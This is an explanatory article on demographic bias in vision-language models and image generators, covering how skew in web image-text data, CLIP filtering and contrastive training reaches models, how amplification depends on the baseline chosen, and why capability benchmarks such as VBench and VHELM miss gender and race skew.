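# Demographic Bias in Vision-Language Models and the Effect of Preference Alignment

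## What are vision-language models, and what counts as demographic bias in them?

A vision-language model learns from images and text together. These models include encoders, which measure how well a picture and a phrase match; image-reading models, which answer questions about a picture; and image generators, which make a picture from a written prompt. A model shows demographic bias when its outputs or scores differ systematically by a person's perceived gender, race or other group and the task gives no reason for the difference.

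The prompt "a doctor" gives no reason to show a man rather than a woman. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) generated 50 images per profession with each of four image generators. For "a doctor", Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade produced only men, and 88% of the doctors from Meta's Emu were men. Each picture on its own matches the prompt, and common automatic tests would pass it. For example, the VQAScore measure in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) is the probability that an image-reading model answers "Yes" to "Does this figure show 'a doctor'?" It scores each picture separately, so it can't detect that the whole set contains no women.

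Newer and stronger generators show the same pattern. Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored 0.87 on GenEval, which tests whether objects, colours, counts and positions match the prompt. A version with further reinforcement learning scored 0.91, the highest among the models compared in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues used Qwen-Image to generate portraits of hospital staff, with 100 images for each of five wordings per profession. Every surgeon was a man, every nurse was a woman, and the share of men among cardiologists never fell below 99%.

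### Three kinds of system

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known encoder. It consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training uses web images with the captions that came with them, and adjusts both networks until an image and its own caption lie close together and mismatched images and captions lie far apart. For an image *x* and a text *y*, closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

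$$s(x,y)=\frac{I(x)}{\lVert I(x)\rVert}\cdot\frac{T(y)}{\lVert T(y)\rVert}$$

Here *I* is the image network and *T* is the text network. The score can also be used to classify images without further training. For example, a user can compare a photograph with "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse" and choose the phrase with the higher score.

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI team, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which a small network called a projector connects the two. In DatologyAI's own models, the software cuts a large picture into tiles of 384 by 384 pixels, the encoder turns each tile into 729 vectors, and a compression step reduces these to 243. The projector then converts them into the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model processes them like any other input and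 generates its answer word by word.

Image generators work in the opposite direction, from text to image. During training, the developer mixes an image with random noise, and the network learns to predict how to recover the image from the mixture, given the caption. To make a new image, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt.

Vision-language models of one kind often use another kind as a component. Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*), and Qwen-Image uses an image-reading model for the same purpose. An association that a component has learned can therefore affect a different kind of model.

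### From web data to human preferences

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 learned from the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.3 billion captioned images from the public web. An image-reading model starts with an encoder and a language model that have each already been trained at large scale, and its pretraining connects the two. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), developers often freeze both parts at this stage and train only the connector. The survey calls this step "alignment pretraining". Alignment here means bringing image vectors into line with the language model's vectors, not with human preferences.

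The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to example instructions. Image generators go through a similar stage, in which they train on hand-picked images. For Qwen-Image, these had to be clear, richly detailed, bright and photorealistic. Meta trained Emu on 1.1 billion image-text pairs and then on only a few thousand images of high visual quality.

Imitation is limited because many requests have no single right response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) also points out that people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one. Preference alignment uses such judgements in the form of preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt, two outputs, and a record of which output an annotator preferred. For Qwen-Image, annotators compared several images from the same prompt and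 picked the best and the worst.

A reward model turns many such choices into a scoring rule. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, and it learns to give higher numbers to the outputs that annotators preferred. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of output *y* for prompt *x*, the probability that an annotator prefers output *y*<sub>w</sub> to output *y*<sub>l</sub> is

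$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that is one point ahead wins about 73% of comparisons, and one two points ahead wins about 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding five points to every output would change no prediction. The formula also does not include the annotator's reasons. If an annotator chooses one picture because it is sharper and another because of who is in it, the data record both choices in the same way.

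Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, again compared with the reference model. Developers also combine the methods. Qwen-Image went through a large round of DPO and then a smaller round of reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scored groups of images from the same prompt and each image counted as good or bad relative to its group's average.

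Collecting human judgements takes a lot of time and labour, so other models often supply the feedback. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) describes one human ranking effort that took 58 annotators and domain experts two months. One less labour-intensive method in the survey uses CLIP's rescaled similarity score as the reward for a captioning model. The model learns to write captions that CLIP scores highly, so any demographic associations in CLIP also shape what it learns.

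Many image-reading models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, rather than preference judgements. Training for encoders like CLIP normally ends after pretraining, so preference alignment is relevant to them mainly when they are used as components of other systems or to judge those systems.

### What counts as demographic bias

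Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, define social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. For vision-language models, the definition also has to include the task. An image generator that produces a picture of a woman for "a female surgeon" is following the prompt. The prompt "a surgeon" leaves gender, race and age open, but a realistic portrait has to depict a particular person, so the model fills in what the prompt leaves out.

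One form of bias is unequal accuracy. The classic example predates current models. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial systems that classified faces by gender. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), the systems were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on more than 30% of darker-skinned women. Lee and colleagues give a fairness criterion that fits such cases, called equality of odds, which requires that among people with the same correct answer, the chance of a given answer is the same in every group. The criterion can't be applied to a request for a picture of "a doctor", because the request has no correct gender.

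A different problem is stereotyped association, in which a model connects a group with a role, a trait or a degree of worth that the task did not mention. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) prompted 27 image generators with a racial, ethnic or national group, a sex and an occupation, but never mentioned looks. They scored the resulting faces with automatic measures of attractiveness. Under both main measures, the faces from "White" prompts scored higher than those from "Black" and "Nigerian" prompts in every generator.

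The measures themselves favour white faces to some extent, so the researchers also applied them to photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces on the two measures was 0.23 and 0.38 standardised units in the photographs, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated images. The generators therefore add to the gap beyond any bias in the measures. How large the gap looks to a human viewer is less certain, because the automatic scores agree only moderately with human ratings.

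The all-male doctors are a case of skew in who is shown, a bias that exists only in the set of images and not in any single one. Balestri tested two commercial generators with four phrases that specify nothing about a person, such as "a person" and "someone", and made 1,600 images with each. Google's Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) showed women in 93.7% of its images, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 showed men in 70.6%. A classifier labelled about 96% of the people from both generators as white. GPT Image 1.5's results varied greatly with wording, from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone". An auditor who used only one of these prompts could have reported either result as the model's default.

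Generated images of workers more often show a male majority, which grows with rank, but they can also skew towards women, even in prestigious jobs. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* covers 4,400 images of anaesthesia, pain and intensive-care staff from four generators. On average, 68.5% of the images showed men, and up to 90% did in leadership roles. In the hospital portraits of Vandewiele and colleagues, however, 77% of the surgeons generated by FLUX.1-dev were women.

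A model can show one form of bias without another, so balancing which groups appear in its images would not remove a bias in how it depicts them. Alvero and colleagues requested the same number of images for every group, and the difference in attractiveness still appeared.

### Amplified compared with what?

Bias amplification means that a skew is larger after some step than before it, or larger in a model than in its data. Seshadri and colleagues measured it for occupations in Stable Diffusion with a simple formula:

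$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

*G* is the percentage of women in the generated images for an occupation, and *T* is the percentage in the training images. For engineers, 10% of the generated images showed women, and 25% of the training images whose captions mentioned an engineer did. The generated images are 40 percentage points from an even split and the training images are 25 points from it, so the amplification is 15 points.

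That result depends on which training images are counted. Captions often state a person's gender, especially when it is unexpected for the occupation. In the training data, 68% of examples with female mechanics had a gender word in the caption, against 30% of those with male mechanics. The prompt "a photo of the face of an engineer" contains no such word. Among training images whose captions also didn't mention gender, only 10% of the engineers were women, and the amplification disappeared. Across 62 occupations, restricting the comparison to such captions reduced Stable Diffusion 1.4's average amplification from 12.57 points to 8.66. It fell to 4.35 when the researchers also selected captions worded like the prompts. Much of the apparent amplification thus came from a mismatch between captions and prompts, though some remained.

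Other audits compare generated images with the workforce. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used US labour statistics for 2023, in which women make up 16% of engineers. Setting that figure beside those of Seshadri and colleagues gives four verdicts on the same generated share of 10%:

| Baseline | Women among engineers | The generated share of 10% is |
|---|---|---|
| Training images with "engineer" in the caption | 25% | 15 points lower |
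| The same, without gender words in the caption | 10% | equal |
| US workforce, 2023 | 16% | 6 points lower |
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points lower |

Changing the baseline can even reverse the direction of the measured bias. Women are 9% of US pilots in the statistics that Gupta and Brown used. Three older versions of Stable Diffusion showed women in 12 to 20% of their pilot images, which overrepresents women compared with the workforce but greatly underrepresents them compared with an equal split.

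Labour statistics also require a choice of country, year and job category. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% women for "cleaner", which covers both janitors (29% women) and housekeeping cleaners (89% women). The choice of reference group can also change the result. *Generative AI in Medicine* found that generated images of doctors partly matched practising physicians in the United States, but showed too few women compared with doctors in specialist training, who represent the profession's future. *Seeing Is Believing?* found that 82% of the specialty doctors in images from two generators were men, compared with 47% of doctors in the English health service. *BAFIS* (2026) compares images from German prompts with statistics from Germany's Federal Employment Agency.

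None of these baselines isolates the effect of preference alignment. Measuring that effect requires comparing the aligned model with the same model immediately before alignment. Suppose women are 25% of the engineers in the training images, 15% in the pretrained model's outputs and 10% in its outputs after preference alignment. Alignment then accounts for 5 points of the 15-point gap between the training images and the aligned model. If alignment had instead raised the share from 15% to 20%, it would have reduced the bias, although women would still be a smaller share of engineers than in the training images.

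Comparing releases cannot replace this test, because successive releases can differ in data, architecture and tuning all at once. Alvero and colleagues give this reason for not attributing the changes they saw between releases to any one cause. The same problem applies to Gupta and Brown's results, which show an average distance from an even split of 28.9 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 31.5 in version 2.1, 32.5 in XL and 29.1 in 3 Medium.

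### Parity as a zero point

The amplification formula uses 50 as its zero point. This does not mean that half of all engineers are women, or that half of all pictures of engineers should show women. Auditors use 50 because it stays the same across countries and years, and because employment data can't provide a baseline for a term like "a person", which names no occupation.

Parity is not necessarily a good target. The corresponding rule in classification, demographic parity, requires that every group receive positive decisions at the same rate. Lee and colleagues repeat a standard criticism of this rule, that a lender who must approve every group at the same rate may have to approve applicants who do not qualify. The criticism has less force for image generators, since nobody has to qualify to appear in a picture, but that does not settle what share of a generator's images should show each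 group.

This question arises in Hammad and Sowah's results for DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator from 2023. It showed women in 82% of its doctor images and 73% of its pilot images. OpenAI's software had rewritten the prompts before they reached the generator. In one case, it turned "a doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. Both percentages are far from an even split, and the pilot figure is even further from the actual share of pilots who are women. An audit can report both differences, but which one to reduce depends on what the images are for.

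### Why audits speak of perceived gender and race

The people in generated images do not exist, so they have no identity for an audit to record. Lee and colleagues note that labels for photographs of real people depend on an annotator's impression unless the people have described themselves. Audits therefore report the gender or race that a viewer or classifier assigns. Perceived gender or race is also the relevant measure for skew and stereotyping, since a picture can only reinforce a stereotype through what people see in it.

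The labels also contain errors. Vandewiele and colleagues sorted 15,000 images by eye and reported almost no doubtful cases. Gupta and Brown used a face-analysis program called DeepFace and checked 50 of its labels by hand. It agreed with the single human reviewer on 48, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain a skew of 30 points but could explain one of three. Seshadri and colleagues labeled images with CLIP and kept only those where it gave a probability of at least 0.9. The image generator they audited also uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, so the labeler and the audited model share a component. All three audits used only two gender categories, which leaves out non-binary people.

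Race is harder still, because its categories differ between societies. Some researchers measure skin tone instead, often on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale or the ten-step Monk scale. Dermatologists developed the Fitzpatrick scale to estimate how skin responds to ultraviolet light, and the Monk scale covers darker skin better. But measured skin tone also depends on how a picture is made. Balestri corrected for lighting and excluded eyes and lips, but still found that blush on the cheeks of generated women probably made their skin register as darker.

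## How does bias in image-text data reach the model?

Most public training data for encoders and image generators comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. A program collects each image on a page with its alt text, the short description that websites attach for people who can't see the image. Developers then filter these pairs and train on what remains. Bias can enter through the images, the alt text, the filter or the training.

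### Who appears, and with which words

LAION-400M is a public dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran a person detector over all the images they could still download. They found 200 million people who appeared large enough to classify, in 107.5 million images. Three image-reading models labelled a sample of these people, and the researchers trained classifiers on the cases where the models agreed. Two human annotators then checked 648 images. In these images, the gender classifier never confused men with women, although it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing where the annotators chose "unclear". The race labels are much less certain, but the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the classifier.

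Men made up 42% of the people and women 35%. About 28% appeared white, roughly four times as many as appeared Black, the next largest group. More than half showed no clear sign of race.

Demographic groups differ more in how they are captioned than in how often they appear. In images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than in the dataset as a whole. People perceived as Black appeared 51% more often and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often, while white and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. Some of these captions may describe a victim or a police officer rather than a criminal, but an encoder learns from the pairing either way. The captions also differed in emotional tone. Excluding neutral captions, 21% of those for images of women were negative, compared with 33% for men and 40% for people perceived as Middle Eastern.

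Bias can also come from what captions omit. Seshadri and colleagues found that 59.5% of captions mentioning an occupation also stated a gender. Captions state gender more often when it is unusual for the job, so those that say only "mechanic" mostly accompany pictures of men, even when the data contain many female mechanics.

### What filtering removes

Alt text is often a file name or advertising copy, so developers discard image-text pairs that don't seem to match. The standard method uses an existing CLIP model to compute the similarity of each image and caption, and keeps the pairs above a threshold. The existing model's associations therefore help determine what the next model learns from. The threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filters, keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity.

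This method is still used as a baseline. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) compares it with a coding agent that writes its own filter and revises it based on the benchmark score of a CLIP model trained on the filtered data.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied the top-30% rule to 12.8 million pairs. In a sample of about 11,000 images with a single face, men outnumbered women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, though men's share of the faces rose only from about 59% to 62%. The researchers call this widening of an existing gap exclusion amplification.

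The pattern does not hold for every group. Among people under 20, girls and young women were more common than boys and young men and passed the filter more often. When the researchers grouped the same faces by race, images in the Black group passed most often, those in the white group second least often, and those in the Asian group least often. The results for captions were clearer. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% overall, as expected of a filter trained on English text. Hong and colleagues caution that such gaps need not come from CLIP's associations with a group, because some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text.

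Larger datasets do not solve this problem. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion image-text pairs at Google DeepMind and found that CLIP-based filtering reduced cultural diversity even at that size. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly filters its own training data, and warns that it tends to keep examples that fit what it has already learned, possibly at the expense of minority views. The method mixes in other data to counteract this.

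### How training turns co-occurrence into closeness

CLIP trains on batches of *N* image-caption pairs. With *s*(*x*, *y*) as the cosine similarity of image *x* and text *y*, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s(x_i,y_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s(x_j,y_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image *i*, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the correct image for caption *i*. The temperature τ controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. In CLIP, τ is about 0.01, so the model multiplies every cosine by about 100 before computing the probabilities.

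The formula makes no reference to gender. But if most images captioned "engineer" show men, a man's face is useful evidence for matching that caption, and the loss falls when the vector for "engineer" moves towards pictures of men. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) treats the trained score as an estimate of how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance. With ideal training,

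$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau}\approx\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}+\text{constant}$$

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and each image shows one person:

| | Caption has "engineer" | Other caption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a man | 80 | 520 | 600 |
| Image of a woman | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If gender and occupation were unrelated, 60 of the 100 engineers would be men and 40 would be women. Men appear with the word 80/60 = 1.33 times as often as expected by chance, and women 20/40 = 0.5 times as often. The natural logarithms of these ratios differ by 0.98. Multiplying that difference by the temperature of 0.01 gives a gap of about 0.01 in cosine similarity. This small gap makes a picture of a man 2.7 times as probable a match for "engineer" as an otherwise identical picture of a woman.

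If the engineers had been 60 men and 40 women, the gap would be zero, even though men would still be the majority. In this idealised case, the association depends on which words accompany each group, not on the group's size.

Real encoders only approximate this ideal. They have to fit millions of words and scenes into vectors of several hundred numbers, so associations can also spread indirectly. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang et al., 2024) gives the example of pilots. Even if a dataset shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, a model may still associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery may appear with men elsewhere in the data.

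### How much of the bias gets through

Girrbach and colleagues tested how well co-occurrence predicts the bias of trained models. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they counted how often the accompanying images showed only women rather than only men. They also measured how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. A linear fit between the two measures explained 57 to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test photographs. A linear fit also explained 64% and 63% of the variation in the share of women in images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, even though those models were trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B.

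The result is strong evidence that the words most skewed in the data are also the most skewed in the model. It does not rule out amplification, because a straight line would still fit perfectly if a model doubled the skew of every word. The remaining variation may come from indirect associations, the training process or measurement error. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

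Experiments that change the training data provide more direct evidence of cause. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, some on the original web data and some on a version with balanced genders and no correlation between gender and occupation. Training on the balanced data reduced both the models' overall skew toward one gender and their association of genders with occupations. Training longer on the original data strengthened the occupational associations.

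The two kinds of bias also responded differently to the order of training. The general preference followed whichever data came last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. The occupational associations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A short final stage can therefore change a model's default gender while leaving much of its occupational bias in place. The researchers concluded that balanced data alone is not enough to make a model fair in use.

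In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) audited four trained encoders for these associations in healthcare occupations. Two were OpenAI CLIP models and two came from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains similar models. For each of 33 prompts, such as "Photo of a dentist", the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring faces from FairFace, a demographically balanced set of 108,501 face photographs. Averaged over the four encoders, men made up 4% of the faces for "nurse", 10% for "hospital receptionist", 68% for "surgeon", 82% for "cardiologist" and 91% for "ambulance driver".

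Nothing in the prompts justifies preferring one face to another. But the top 100 are less than 0.1% of the photographs, and selecting only the highest scores can turn a tiny difference in similarity into a nearly all-male or all-female set. The percentages are a good measure of what image search users would see, but they overstate how far apart the vectors are.

Some results also varied greatly between encoders. The share of men for "dermatologist" was 81% in one OpenCLIP model and 13% in the other, although both were trained on LAION-2B. Race results varied even more. "Indian" was the most common label for 28 of the 33 occupations in the first model but only 9 in the second, so the title's claim about surgeons does not hold for encoders in general.

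### Does the dataset matter more than the architecture?

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of encoders. It covers 131 CLIP-type models, which between them use 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. The models range from 102 million to 5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

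The researchers measured intrinsic bias, meaning bias in the vectors themselves, before anyone uses the model for a task. Their tests adapt a method from psychology. Let *X* and *Y* be vectors for two groups, such as women and men, and let *A* and *B* be vectors for pleasant and unpleasant things. For each vector *w*, the test takes its average cosine similarity to *A* minus its average similarity to *B*, written *s*(*w*, *A*, *B*). The effect size is

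$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

A positive *d* means the model associates the first group more strongly with pleasant things. The researchers ordered the groups so that positive values match associations documented in people: women over men, European Americans over African Americans, and young people over old. They also compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons. Combining pictures and words in different ways gave 26 tests and 3,406 results across all models.

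About 79% of the results were positive. The effects were large for flowers (1.34 on average) and instruments (1.49), but much smaller for gender (0.36) and race (0.25). The average effect for age was close to zero, with wide variation.

A regression then estimated the effect of each design choice. The dataset was the only significant predictor, while architecture, number of parameters and dataset size had no significant effect. The baseline was Conceptual 12M, whose creators had replaced people's names with a generic marker. Compared with it, seven other groups of datasets had coefficients between 0.31 and 0.40. Datasets that a neural network had filtered to improve benchmark performance had the highest coefficient, 0.61.

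This supports the idea that data selection matters, but the datasets differ in many ways besides their filters. The regression also pools all the tests, so the "bias" coefficient rises even when a dataset leads a model to associate flowers with pleasantness. Two architectures trained on the same data can still differ on individual words, as the dermatologist result shows, even though the average effect of architecture is near zero.

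Ghate and colleagues also compared intrinsic bias with performance on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. They summarise the result as a correlation of 0.3 to 0.8: models with more intrinsic bias often performed better. The individual tests give a more mixed picture:

- For flowers and insects, the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.69, and for instruments and weapons from 0.71 to 0.82.
- For race, the only significant correlation was 0.35, in the test that used images alone.
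- For gender, the significant correlations were negative, at -0.51 and -0.27.

The high correlations therefore come from tests that involve no social group. A model that places flowers near pleasant images has learned something most people would accept as true, so it is unsurprising that such models also classify images well. The race result suggests that better performance can accompany a harmful association, but a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between models.

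The researchers read the negative gender results as a shift towards associating men with pleasant things. But the average model favoured women, so the same shift could bring many models closer to neutral.

These correlations show that better performance did not reliably come with less bias. They cannot show that improving performance causes bias, because the better models often trained on different data, which could affect both measures. Many models also share a dataset, so the 131 models are not independent observations.

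### Does more data make the bias worse?

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared OpenCLIP models of the same architecture trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en. They used 597 standardised portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender, all in the same grey T-shirt. Each model had to choose among eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table gives the percentage of men labelled "criminal" by a larger model, ViT-L-14, and a smaller one, ViT-B-32:

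| Men in the portraits | Larger model, 400M | Larger model, 2B | Smaller model, 400M | Smaller model, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.4 | 77.4 | 99.5 | 79.6 |
| Latino | 1.9 | 71.2 | 98.1 | 51.0 |
| White | 8.1 | 61.3 | 89.3 | 33.3 |
| Asian | 0.0 | 28.9 | 88.9 | 9.6 |

With the larger training dataset, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose by 65 percentage points in the larger model and fell by 20 in the smaller one. Both models then applied the label to nearly four in five Black men, a higher share than for any other group.

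In the larger model, "suspicious person" fell for Black men by about as much as "criminal" rose, while "human being" hardly changed, so the model had mostly exchanged one offensive label for another. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could easily reverse the results.

LAION-2B-en was larger than LAION-400M and had a looser filter. An earlier audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), found that the rate of hateful, targeted or aggressive captions was nearly 12% higher in LAION-2B-en than in LAION-400M.

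Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of dataset size better, because they drew their datasets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs at random from the same 100 billion. Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs reduced differences in accuracy between groups, but did not change the models' skew toward one gender or their association of gender with occupations. Together with the regression by Ghate and colleagues, this suggests that the amount of data matters less than its content.

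Dataset size may still affect which biases a model picks up. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied judgements of character based on faces. The larger a CLIP model's dataset, the more closely the pattern of its judgements resembled that of humans. Stable Diffusion models that use CLIP to read prompts had also learned such biases.

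### The bias amplification paradox

Stable Diffusion 1.4 appears to amplify the skew in its training data. Seshadri and colleagues call this a paradox, because a model that learns to reproduce its data should have about the same skew as the data. Most of the apparent amplification came from differences between the training captions and the test prompts. Matching the wording alone lowered average amplification from 12.57 percentage points to 6.76, and correcting for both wording and stated gender lowered it to 4.35.

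After both corrections, 1.11 points (statistically indistinguishable from zero) remained with the prompt "a photo of the face of" a worker, but 8.72 points remained with "a portrait photo of" a worker.

The researchers then used the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, 95% below the first estimate. Part of this drop is expected, because the generator followed a caption's stated gender 98% of the time. Amplification was still 2.05 points for captions that stated no gender, which is the more informative result.

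The generator thus mostly reproduced associations already in its data. The CLIP text encoder, which processes the prompts, may be one source of the rest. OpenAI has not released the encoder's training data, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the image data.

Someone who types a short prompt gets equally skewed images whether the generator exaggerated the bias in its training data or copied the part of the data that resembles the prompt. The cause matters to developers, because rewriting captions to resemble real prompts would address a mismatch in wording but not an association that the generator had strengthened.

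## Why do capability benchmarks miss demographic bias?

A capability benchmark measures a model's overall performance on tasks such as answering questions about photographs or making videos that match a prompt. Developers usually report the result as an average, which people use to compare models. A model can score well and still have a large demographic bias.

### An average dilutes errors on small groups

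Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and 50 of them show people from a group on which the model is right only 60% of the time. On the other 950 items it is right 95% of the time. Its total score is

$$\frac{950\times 0.95+50\times 0.60}{1000}=93.25\%$$

A model with 95% accuracy on every group would score 95%, so the 35-point gap between groups lowers the total by only 1.75 points. In general, if a group makes up a share *p* of the items and accuracy on it is *g* points lower, the total falls by *p* × *g* points.

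A reader could easily take such a difference for chance. Two equally good models, each tested on a separate random sample of 1,000 questions, would often score a point or more apart, and a difference of up to about two points would not be surprising. Reporting accuracy for each group would reveal the gap, but this requires group labels and enough items from each group.

### Questions with one right answer

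Most benchmark questions about images can be answered from the picture or general knowledge. For example, a model may have to say where a photograph of Mount Fuji was taken. Splitting the results by demographic group can reveal unequal accuracy, but it reveals little about stereotyped associations, because the model never has to make assumptions about a person. A model could show small gaps between groups on exam questions but much larger ones in the stories it writes about the same people.

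*PAIRS*, a test for image-reading models, works differently. It shows a person and asks, for example, whether this is a dentist or a dental hygienist, although nothing in the picture settles the question. *VHELM* (2024), an evaluation suite from Stanford University and several partners, includes PAIRS with an added option, "unclear", which counts as the correct answer. The results for two models from Anthropic's Claude 3 family show how much this changes the comparison:

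| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, questions about everyday photographs | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| A-OKVQA, questions that also need general knowledge | 73.6% | 72.9% |
| PAIRS, questions the picture cannot settle | 58.7% | 13.0% |

The two models were within a point of each other on both ordinary tests, but Sonnet guessed about people far more often. The PAIRS score does not show whether those guesses followed race or gender, because a model that guessed at random would score as badly as one that always chose the stereotype. A model can also score low by ignoring the instruction to reply with a single option, which VHELM found many models with public weights did.

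### What tests of generated images measure

Tests of image and video generators mostly measure visual quality and how well the output matches the prompt. *VBench* (2023), a test suite for video generators, replaced a single score with 16, because a single number can hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. Seven scores cover quality, including flicker, smooth motion and sharpness, and nine cover the match with the prompt, including objects, colours, actions and style.

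None of the 16 scores measures who appears in the videos, so a hundred clear videos of surgeons can get perfect scores even if all the surgeons are white men. The aesthetic quality score comes from a program trained on human ratings, so if the raters preferred some faces to others, a generator that favors those faces could score higher.

A later version of the suite treats bias separately. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VBench++*, used 90 prompts that leave gender open, such as "The portrait of a nurse", and generated ten videos for each. If *m* and *f* are the shares of videos showing men and women, the score is

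$$b=1-\left(\left|m-\tfrac12\right|+\left|f-\tfrac12\right|\right)$$

An even split scores 100%, a seven-to-three split scores 60%, and ten videos of the same gender score 0%. The table compares this score with imaging quality, which penalises blur, noise and overexposure. The last column is calculated from the gender score.

| Video generator | Imaging quality | Gender score (higher is more even) | Average share of the more common gender |
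|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter 0.9 | 57.2% | 39.6% | 80% |
| ModelScope | 58.6% | 36.7% | 82% |
| LaVie | 61.9% | 22.9% | 89% |
| CogVideo | 41.0% | 21.6% | 89% |
| Show-1 | 58.7% | 16.7% | 92% |
| VideoCrafter 2.0 | 67.2% | 14.3% | 93% |

Readers can learn almost nothing about a video model's gender skew from its imaging quality score. VideoCrafter gained ten points in imaging quality between its two versions, while its videos became more skewed toward one gender. But CogVideo, which had by far the worst imaging quality, was also more skewed than ModelScope.

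With only ten videos per prompt, a generator that chose each person's gender by a fair coin toss would get a gender score of about 75%, because chance alone makes most sets uneven. All-male engineers and all-female nurses would also get the same score, so it does not show whether a skew follows stereotypes. The skin-tone scores are harder to interpret because three of the six generators scored below 18.4%, which should be the lowest possible value under the published formula. A generator would get that score if it showed only one of three skin-tone groups.

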